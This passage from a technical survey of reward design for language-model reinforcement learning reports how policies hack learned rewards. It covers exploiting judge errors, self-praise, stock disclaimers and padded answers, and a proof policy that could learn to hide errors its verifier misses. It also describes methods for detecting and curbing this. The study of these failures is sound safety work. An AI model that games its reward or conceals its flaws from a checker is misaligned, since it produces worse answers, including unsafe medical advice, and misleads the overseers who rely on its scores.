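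They therefore treated a high score as a warning and kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They also trained the policy on code first, because unit tests were the hardest reward to hack, then added mathematics and finally everything else. This order was meant to let the policy reach its best performance on the tasks with the weakest rewards before reward hacking set in. DeepSeek's 400-step limit serves the same purpose.

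With both changes, a 150-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder of two test sets and from 64.4 to 67.6 in human evaluation. Prompt selection accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained on the test set. In a smaller model, selection made no difference for the first 2,000 steps, but the policy trained on selected prompts then kept improving until step 4,000, while the baseline leveled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse, so more data hurt when the reward model scored it badly.

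The generative reward model had another weakness, unrelated to exploits. Without a known answer, it could distinguish responses that differed in many words but gave nearly equal scores to similar ones. Programs, and the same kind of model with a known answer, separated similar responses much better. The policy's responses became less varied during training, so a reward that registered only large differences would have given the policy less and less to learn from. The researchers noted that retraining the reward model can reduce reward hacking, but that the loss of variety then limits further progress.

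They also found that reinforcement learning did only about as well as sampling five responses from the starting model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing the best of five gives a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats from the starting model, by the formula for best-of-n sampling. This is a small gain for thousands of training steps, and it suggests that much of the improvement a preference reward can produce is available very early.

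### Ranking responses within limits set by a program

Routing doesn't help with a task that a program can check only some of the time. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems whose answers come in awkward formats. On 750 responses, their best program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A mathematics reward model with a low passing score accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The researchers wanted to combine the program's precision with the reward model's ability to recognize correct answers that the program missed.

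Their method, HERO, first splits a group of responses into those that the program accepts and those that it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set. Let $z$ be a response's position in its own set, from 0 for the lowest reward model score to 1 for the highest. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} (1-\beta) + 2\beta z & \text{if the program accepts the response} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if it rejects the response} \end{cases}$$

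Accepted responses always score between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$, and rejected ones between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are set to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check, and to 0.1 for harder or mixed sets so that the reward model contributes more.

Suppose the policy gives four responses, and the reward model overrates a wrong one. The table applies HERO with widths of 0.05, and its last three columns show each response's GRPO advantage under three rewards.

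| Response | Program | Reward model score | HERO reward | Advantage, program only | Advantage, reward model only | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 6 | 1.05 | +1.00 | +1.10 | +1.09 |
| B | Accepts | 2 | 0.95 | +1.00 | −0.37 | +0.90 |
| C | Rejects | 5 | 0.05 | −1.00 | +0.73 | −0.90 |
| D | Rejects | −1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.46 | −1.09 |

With the reward model alone, training would discourage the correct response B and encourage the wrong response C. If the program's 1 or 0 were added to the reward model's scores, C would still outscore B, 5 to 3. Under HERO, no rejected response can outscore an accepted one as long as the two widths add up to less than 1.

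Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems at a time. They tested it on four benchmarks where a program could check the answers and two where GPT-4o had to compare them with the answer key.

| Training problems | Reward | Checkable benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
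| Easy to check | Program | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Program | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO beat each of its components used alone on both kinds of training problem. Training on the hard-to-check problems with the program alone left the model slightly worse on the checkable benchmarks than before training, presumably because the program rejected so many correct answers.

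The separate ranges matter a great deal. Averaging the two rewards instead, with three different weights, gave a best result of 58.7 on the checkable benchmarks and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-check benchmarks. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. Part of its advantage came from another step, which gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but HERO still scored 60.8 and 69.4 without it. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference.

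HERO constrains the reward model less than the narrow ranges suggest. If the program rejects all four responses, they form a single set, and only the reward model separates them. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the narrowness of the range. With the scores in the example, the advantages would be +1.10, −0.37, +0.73 and −1.46, the same as without the program. The reward model alone therefore determines the advantages on problems that the policy never solves or always solves.

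Tao and colleagues wanted the reward model to provide a signal in such groups because an answer check provides none. Much of the benefit seems to come from ranking rejected responses. When the reward model ranked only those, and every accepted response earned the same reward, the scores were 61.4 and 68.4, compared with 58.3 and 61.0 for the program alone. But if a policy in a much longer run found an error in the reward model, training would reinforce exploiting it most freely in groups where every response fails.

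### The same reward model on different problems

*Hybrid Reinforcement* provides some of the clearest evidence about where a learned reward breaks. Its appendix reports the MATH-500 accuracy of policies trained with the reward model alone on four sets of problems. On two sets of easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to between 75% and 80% and stayed there. On the hard-to-check problems, the average reward climbed from below 5 to more than 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150. On a mixture of easy- and hard-to-check problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 but was close to zero at step 150.

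The reward model was the same in all four runs, so neither its architecture nor its average accuracy can explain why only two collapsed. Its developers had trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. It seems to have stayed reliable on similar problems and failed on unfamiliar ones, which supports the idea that learned rewards break on problems outside their training data. The runs were too short, though, to show how long it would have stayed reliable on familiar problems.

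In the main results, the model trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model scores 79.6 on MATH-500. That score must come from a checkpoint before the collapse or from another run, so HERO's 1.7-point lead over this model on the checkable benchmarks understates the difference between them.

Even on familiar problems, the reward model's accuracy varied. The researchers took the responses from one training step and calculated, for each problem, how often the reward model ranked a correct response above a wrong one. The median was 92%, but on 13.7% of the problems it did little better or worse than chance.

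### Dividing the work within one score

A program can also do part of a judge's work on a single response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a language model works through a list of criteria. For some, it decides whether the response earns no credit, half credit or full credit. For others, it is instructed to find the relevant answer and pass it to a scoring program without judging whether it is correct. The judge in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment similarly only listed the features that an explanation cited. The judge can still make a mistake in extracting the answer, but the response's confident tone can't change how the program scores what was extracted.

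Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained to follow instructions with a similar mix of rewards. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), programs check requirements such as length, and a language model judges those that call for interpretation. Moonshot also checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, because a policy might learn to use such claims to get a higher score from the judge, though they wouldn't affect a program that counts words.

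Programs can contribute much less to the reward when the output is a long report. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training for research agents, which search for information and write up what they find. A language model scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a rubric. The weighted average of these scores is the largest part of the reward, with smaller parts for format, citation quality and tool use. Because the learned reward is the main signal, its errors matter more than in HERO. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents one such error, in which judges give full credit for criteria that a response only partly meets.

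### Retraining the critic on checkable tasks

Pan and colleagues point out that even a small rewording produces a sequence that probably was not in a fixed reward model's training data. This may help explain why the model's scores can change substantially when only the surface of a response changes. Retraining helps, but it requires new labels.

Moonshot gets some of these labels from programs. For tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, ranking its responses by comparing them in pairs using several rubrics. Some rubrics describe the general qualities Moonshot wants from its assistant, and others are rules intended to eliminate reward hacking. The company's data team also wrote rubrics for particular instructions. K2 first learned to judge from preference data during fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training the critic on the policy's latest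 responses to problems with verifiable rewards. Programs had already scored those responses, so the new labels took almost no extra work to produce.

These labels don't directly measure the quality of stories or advice. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* argues that what the critic learns from checkable problems carries over to subjective ones and keeps its standards current as the policy changes. Some of it may well carry over, since a critic that learns to notice a contradiction in a proof could also notice one in an essay. But the reward model in *Hybrid Reinforcement* had also learned from checkable problems, and it collapsed on other math problems that differed mainly in the form of their answers. A short story differs from checkable problems far more than those did. Unlike that reward model, though, Moonshot's critic was continually updated, so the comparison doesn't show that it would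 fail in the same way.

Two other parts of Kimi K2's training probably help to contain reward hacking, although Moonshot added them for other reasons. Moonshot gives each response a token budget that depends on the task, and cuts off and penalizes responses that exceed it. The stated aim is to avoid longer responses that bring little benefit, but the budget also limits how much a policy can gain by padding its answers. Moonshot also adds a loss that keeps the policy close to a set of high-quality examples so that it doesn't forget them.

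A developer can also test each update before accepting it. *SkillCoach* (2026) revises the rubrics for judging how AI agents use skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. It accepts a revised rubric only if the score from a programmed verifier doesn't get worse and the evidence behind the judgments improves. Greater confidence from the judge doesn't count as an improvement. The verifier reads its results directly from the benchmark's output files, and no language model can change those results. These checks protect against an update that makes the judge both more generous and more certain, which could easily happen if the judge were simply retrained on its own verdicts.

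### A learned reward for proofs

Ten months after leaving mathematical proofs out of R1's training, DeepSeek published a model trained to write them, with a learned reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that answer matching can reward flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right number, and that many proof problems have no final answer to match. (The first author is Zhihong Shao, who is not the Shao of *Spurious Rewards*.)

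A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to read a proof, list its problems and predict the mathematician's score. If the mathematician gave $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, the verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, provided it used the required format.

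A verifier can still receive the full reward if it correctly predicts that a proof deserves 0 but reports errors that don't exist. The researchers addressed this with meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained another model on these ratings to judge whether the problems in an analysis were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, so it is weaker evidence than expert ratings would have been.

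*EnGRICH* (2026) applies a related check to a generative reward model that compares two responses. The system removes the final choice from the model's critique before passing it to a frozen verifier. The verifier assesses how the critique deals with a fixed list of key points, and a program calculates a score from that assessment. Removing the choice prevents the verifier from giving a poor argument credit for reaching the right conclusion.

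For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the policy that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the policy gives itself $s'$, and the second-level check rates the self-assessment $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

The next table shows how much honesty is worth when $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
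|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that can't write a correct proof does best by admitting it, but only if the verifier scores the proof correctly, because the formula compares the policy's self-assessment with the verifier's score. If the verifier overlooks a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, the policy earns 0.76 for scoring its own proof 0 but can earn 1 for calling it perfect. If the verifier stopped improving, training would therefore teach the policy to conceal the errors the verifier misses.

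The researchers improved the verifier over repeated rounds. In each round they trained the verifier first and then the policy, whose new proofs contained subtler errors and became training data for the next verifier. At first, experts labeled these proofs with the help of several analyses from the verifier. Later, the labeling was automated. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the second-level check votes on every analysis that reports a problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, it gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

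Repeated analysis works because the verifier only has to detect an error once. If it detects an error in 20% of its analyses, and the analyses are independent, the chance that it misses the error 16 times in a row is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, repeating the analysis won't help, and the automatic label will be wrong. Choudhury's ensemble of reward models had this problem because all of its members made similar mistakes.

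### Did the proof verifier survive long training?

The best evidence that the model learned to write correct proofs, rather than merely to fool the verifier, comes from mathematicians who graded its proofs without relying on the verifier. They judged that it completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, in which the best human score was 90.

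These results also depended on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It could then revise its best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scale of the search makes the verifier's performance more impressive in one respect, because a large search also tends to select proofs that the verifier overrates. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model could usually identify the real errors in its own proofs. In another comparison, Shao and colleagues' model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but they used the verifier to grade the proofs, so that result is weaker evidence about reward hacking.

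A learned reward cannot simply replace an answer check. Each round of training produced a new verifier, so no single one had to last throughout. DeepSeek had called this retraining expensive and complicated in January 2025, and here it also needed a second learned judge. Labeling a proof can take many generated texts, whereas matching a boxed answer takes none. If the verifier analyzes a new proof 16 times, half the analyses report a problem, and the second judge examines each of those eight analyses eight times, one label takes 80 texts.

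DeepSeek accepted this cost for a task that no simple program could score. The overoptimization explanation fits the design well, since nearly every added component prevents some kind of reward hacking. Cost helps explain the timing, because by late 2025 a language model could produce most of the labels, whereas an earlier project would have needed mathematicians throughout.

### Reasoning before scoring

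DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is specialized for proofs. DeepSeek had also developed DeepSeek-GRM, a set of generative reward models for general use, in 2025. For each query, a model writes the principles that a good response should satisfy, then critiques the responses against those principles and scores them. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve both the principles and the critiques. Combining several sampled judgments of the same response makes the scores more accurate but takes more computing time.

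General-purpose models soon overtook the specialized DeepSeek-GRM as judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares reward models on five benchmarks. The 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM, trained on 1.2 million fine-tuning examples and 237,000 reinforcement learning examples, averaged 65.2. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model, averaged 86.4. It has 671 billion parameters, so its size probably explains most of the difference. But a company already training a model that large can use it as a strong judge without collecting data for a separate one.

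Experiments by Huang, Zhao, Raychev and their colleagues showed that such benchmarks can reveal little about what happens when a policy trains against the judge. For a long training run, the main advantage of a generative judge may be that it writes its criticism as text, which a second model or a program can check. DeepSeekMath-V2 and EnGRICH both use this advantage. A scalar reward model produces no comparable text to check.

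### One judge and many specialists in DeepSeek-V4

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its generation and judging together. DeepSeek combined the two roles partly because a scalar reward model needs extensive human annotation, whereas the new judge can use its own reasoning to generalize from a small, varied set of human labels. DeepSeek also calls the resulting scores highly robust.

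Training the judge along with the policy keeps the judge adapted to the policy's current style, much as Moonshot's updates do. But if the shared network can't detect the flaw in an argument, it may write that argument as the policy and accept it as the judge, a risk that a separate judge would reduce. Only labels from outside the network can then correct the error, and the method is appealing because it needs few of them.

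DeepSeek also changed how the different rewards come together. R1's second stage had trained one policy on several kinds of reward at once. For V4, the company trained a separate specialist for each domain, with fine-tuning followed by GRPO on that domain's own rewards. It then combined more than ten of these specialists into one final model by on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes responses, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the specialists. With $\pi$ for the student, $\pi_i$ for specialist $i$ and $w_i$ for that specialist's weight, the student minimizes

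$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

This loss contains no reward. It is lowest when the student matches the relevant specialist exactly, so training doesn't push the student to exploit errors in the specialist's reward further than the specialist did. The student can still copy the bad behavior of a specialist that hacked its reward, but a developer can test each specialist first and retrain a faulty one without retraining the others. DeepSeek gave a different reason for the change, which was to avoid the drop in performance that often comes from training on mixed rewards or averaging the weights of several models.

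Separating the rewards in this way would also have helped in R1's training, where longer use of a preference reward coincided with worse programming performance. NVIDIA used a simpler version of the same idea for Nemotron 3 Super, running RLHF as a separate final round.

If the cost explanation is right, cheap judges should bring learned rewards back into long runs without special protection. Of the pipelines described here, ByteDance's comes closest to this, but test scores under its weakest rewards began to fall after about 2,100 steps. The others rely on an answer key, a program that checks the output, or continual retraining. This is only moderate evidence for the overoptimization explanation, because developers who had read about reward hacking in R1 might have added protection whether or not they needed it.

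Learned judges can also be used in ways that don't decide the final result. In one of DeepSeek-V4's evaluations, the model writes solutions to mathematics problems in ordinary language and filters them using its own judgment. The remaining solutions then guide its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A solution counts only if a strict checker accepts the formal proof, so a bad argument that gets past the learned judge wastes computing time but can't earn a point.

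## Do rubrics graded by language models hold up longer?

DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and other recent systems use rubrics for tasks that no program can score. Rubrics extend an approach like verifiable rewards to medicine, science and writing, but a language model grades the responses.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual construction. For each prompt, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, about seven or eight on average. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the label determines the weight. During training, a judge decides whether the response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

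$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With a single criterion that a program can check, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

One question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

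The table shows how two invented responses score on the rubric for this question, using the weights from training. The cautious one recommends 150 mEq and explains why. The reckless one works through the formula, recommends all 780 mEq, and adds a stock warning about overcorrection.

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
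| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower safe dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Says that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 2.9/5.3 = 0.55 |

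The response with the dangerous dose wins even though the judge has made no mistakes. It also meets the first half of the fourth criterion, and a lenient judge that gave credit for that would raise its reward to 0.68.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, policies trained this way scored up to 31% higher than policies trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing, so part of that gain could come from learning what this judge rates highly. The method also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test whose scoring hardly depends on a judge, so the policy probably learned something useful.

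### How much does a stronger judge help?

Three of the same researchers worked on *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades weren't used in training.

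Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and measured how many of them all three panel members rejected. Let $N$ be 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ be 1 for one that the whole panel rejects, with both 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums run over all the criteria for a fixed set of test prompts.

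| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training (medicine, science) | 10.3%, 19.8% | 4.8%, 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate in medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate in science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

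Even at the first check, the exploitation rate was much higher than the judge's ordinary error rate. That alone is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a criterion can move from fail to pass through either a better response or a judging error, so newly credited criteria will always include a large share of errors. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is much better evidence, since a judge with a fixed rate of random errors wouldn't produce it. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine.

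HealthBench scores, graded by a different model, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge improved until about step 350 and then held steady.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, as the lenient judge did with the bicarbonate calculation. In 35% it credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or just the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The stronger judge seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree, and runs of under 500 steps are too short to show whether a policy would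 eventually learn to exploit them.

A more accurate judge isn't always safer from exploitation. Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited the more accurate of two verifiers more often, though those verifiers compared answers with a reference. In the rubric experiments, the more accurate judges were also safer.

The panel also makes mistakes. On criteria labeled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80, so the panel isn't clearly more accurate. Some of the 15–28% that the panel rejected may therefore have deserved credit, though this is less likely because all three members had to reject a criterion.

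Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without the panel. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much the policy's probability of producing them fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being prompted. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Moya and colleagues' proof that such a failure can't be detected from training logs still holds, because the logs don't include the responses sampled with the rubric in the prompt.

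### When does the decline appear?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed longer runs and tested the policy every 20 steps on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and took the gold score from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score then climbed to 72% while the gold score fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

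A developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen only improvement. The learned verifiers in Huang and colleagues' experiments failed at about the same point, far short of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, though step counts from different systems aren't strictly comparable. Rubrics graded by a weak judge don't appear to last any longer than other learned rewards.

In a controlled experiment, the time a policy took to find a flaw in its reward varied widely. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, such as self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit the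 bonus.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset in instruction following | Onset in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None | Step 68 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | None |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, so it can't explain the differences. Wang and colleagues compared how common each feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. When a feature was about equally common in both, the policy exploited it within about 120 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in bad ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Training for real quality probably suppressed self-praise at first. There were only six such runs, but the result suggests that a flaw can stay hidden for hundreds of steps because good responses contain it less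 often than bad ones do.

Once a policy had found a bias, the habit spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. The required format spread most slowly, and the model could produce it only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 had little effect on the speed.

Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the medical policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

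### Making the target move

Many criteria in large rubric datasets are generic, such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion on thousands of prompts, whatever the answer contains. Li and colleagues found that checker errors shared across problems were the hardest for training to suppress, and a lenient judge can make the same error on almost every prompt when the criterion is generic.

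Yang and colleagues responded by dropping a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All the responses to a prompt share the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. On average, this only shrinks each response's advantage, and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. Dropping criteria also adds noise, mostly to the advantages of responses that owe their lead to one criterion.

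Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the response that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

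With half the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The peaks were about the same, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Randomly dropping criteria helps less when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria express the same requirement, dropping each half the time removes both on only a quarter of the steps. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

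### What the rubric leaves out

Changing which criteria count can't help with qualities that no criterion mentions. To study this problem separately from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from before and after training. In the run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

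On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires the response to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider. A policy can meet it with a stock disclaimer, without any reasoning about safety.

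The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral, because the judges had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it counts against this policy. The stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

It is hard to know in advance what a policy will do wrong, which makes it hard to fix a rubric by adding criteria about what to avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change. They suspected that these criteria, which a language model had written, were too generic to matter.

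*RubricArmor* (Haocheng Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the gaps before training begins. One model writes a response designed to earn full marks despite a serious defect, and another confirms the defect without relying on the rubric. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. A third model then revises the rubric so that the response loses marks. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

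The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method, and training on them produced the best policy in 13 of 15 settings. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the researchers left out the step of writing actual bad responses but kept the rest of the attack. The attacker is a prompted language model that gets only a few attempts per rubric, whereas a policy makes millions in a long training run, so the revised rubrics may still have gaps that would only appear in training.

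### Trading the decisive criterion for minor ones

The reckless bicarbonate answer wins because points for routine details make up for the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much this kind of trade-off harms clinical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 300 steps on a weighted sum of medical criteria, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points it earned on HealthBench's own detailed rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria from physicians about whether the response makes the right decision for the user.

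Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

The reward already contained this incentive before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item from the checklist, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If the effects are additive, a response that does both gains 6.4 points while giving worse advice. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward.

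Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion earns its share of the total weight whatever else the response does. The researchers changed this by sorting the criteria into between two and five groups and giving credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. If the model meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, a small improvement in criterion $i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

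$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}} \times \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group.

Suppose three equally weighted criteria make up 30% of a rubric, and the model always meets the two minor ones but meets the decisive one only 20% of the time. Raising that 20% to 70% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under a sum and 0.15 under grouping. If the decisive criterion stayed at 20% and the model met one of the minor criteria only half the time, raising that minor criterion to 100% would add 0.05 under the sum but only 0.03 under grouping.

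Grouping would also fix the bicarbonate example. If the dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning form one group, and the four criteria about the calculation and the patient's data form another, the cautious answer still scores 0.49, but the reckless one fails both groups and scores zero. This fix fails if the judge wrongly credits the fourth criterion, because the reckless answer then earns the whole second group and beats the cautious one again, 0.51 to 0.49.

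The next table shows what happened to the clinical policy when the researchers changed the reward.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
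| Rewritten groups that also list disqualifying faults | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Every change to how the verdicts were combined helped, but shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy from learning much. The single overall rating did about as well as the rewritten groups, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating worked better than a sum of verdicts.

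Even the best version recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The reward still sums the groups' scores, so extra material still raises it, and the policy's answers remained about three times as long as the original model's. The way scores are combined is therefore one cause of the decline, along with the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues identified.

This decline also came much earlier than the one in *Rubric Dropout*. In a repeat of the weighted-sum run, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. The choice of gold reward probably explains part of the difference. *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger judge but kept a detailed rubric, so its gold score also rewarded coverage and rose for the first 240 steps. A policy may already be getting worse at the main decision while its score on the full checklist is still rising, even under a stricter judge.

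### Letting programs check what they can

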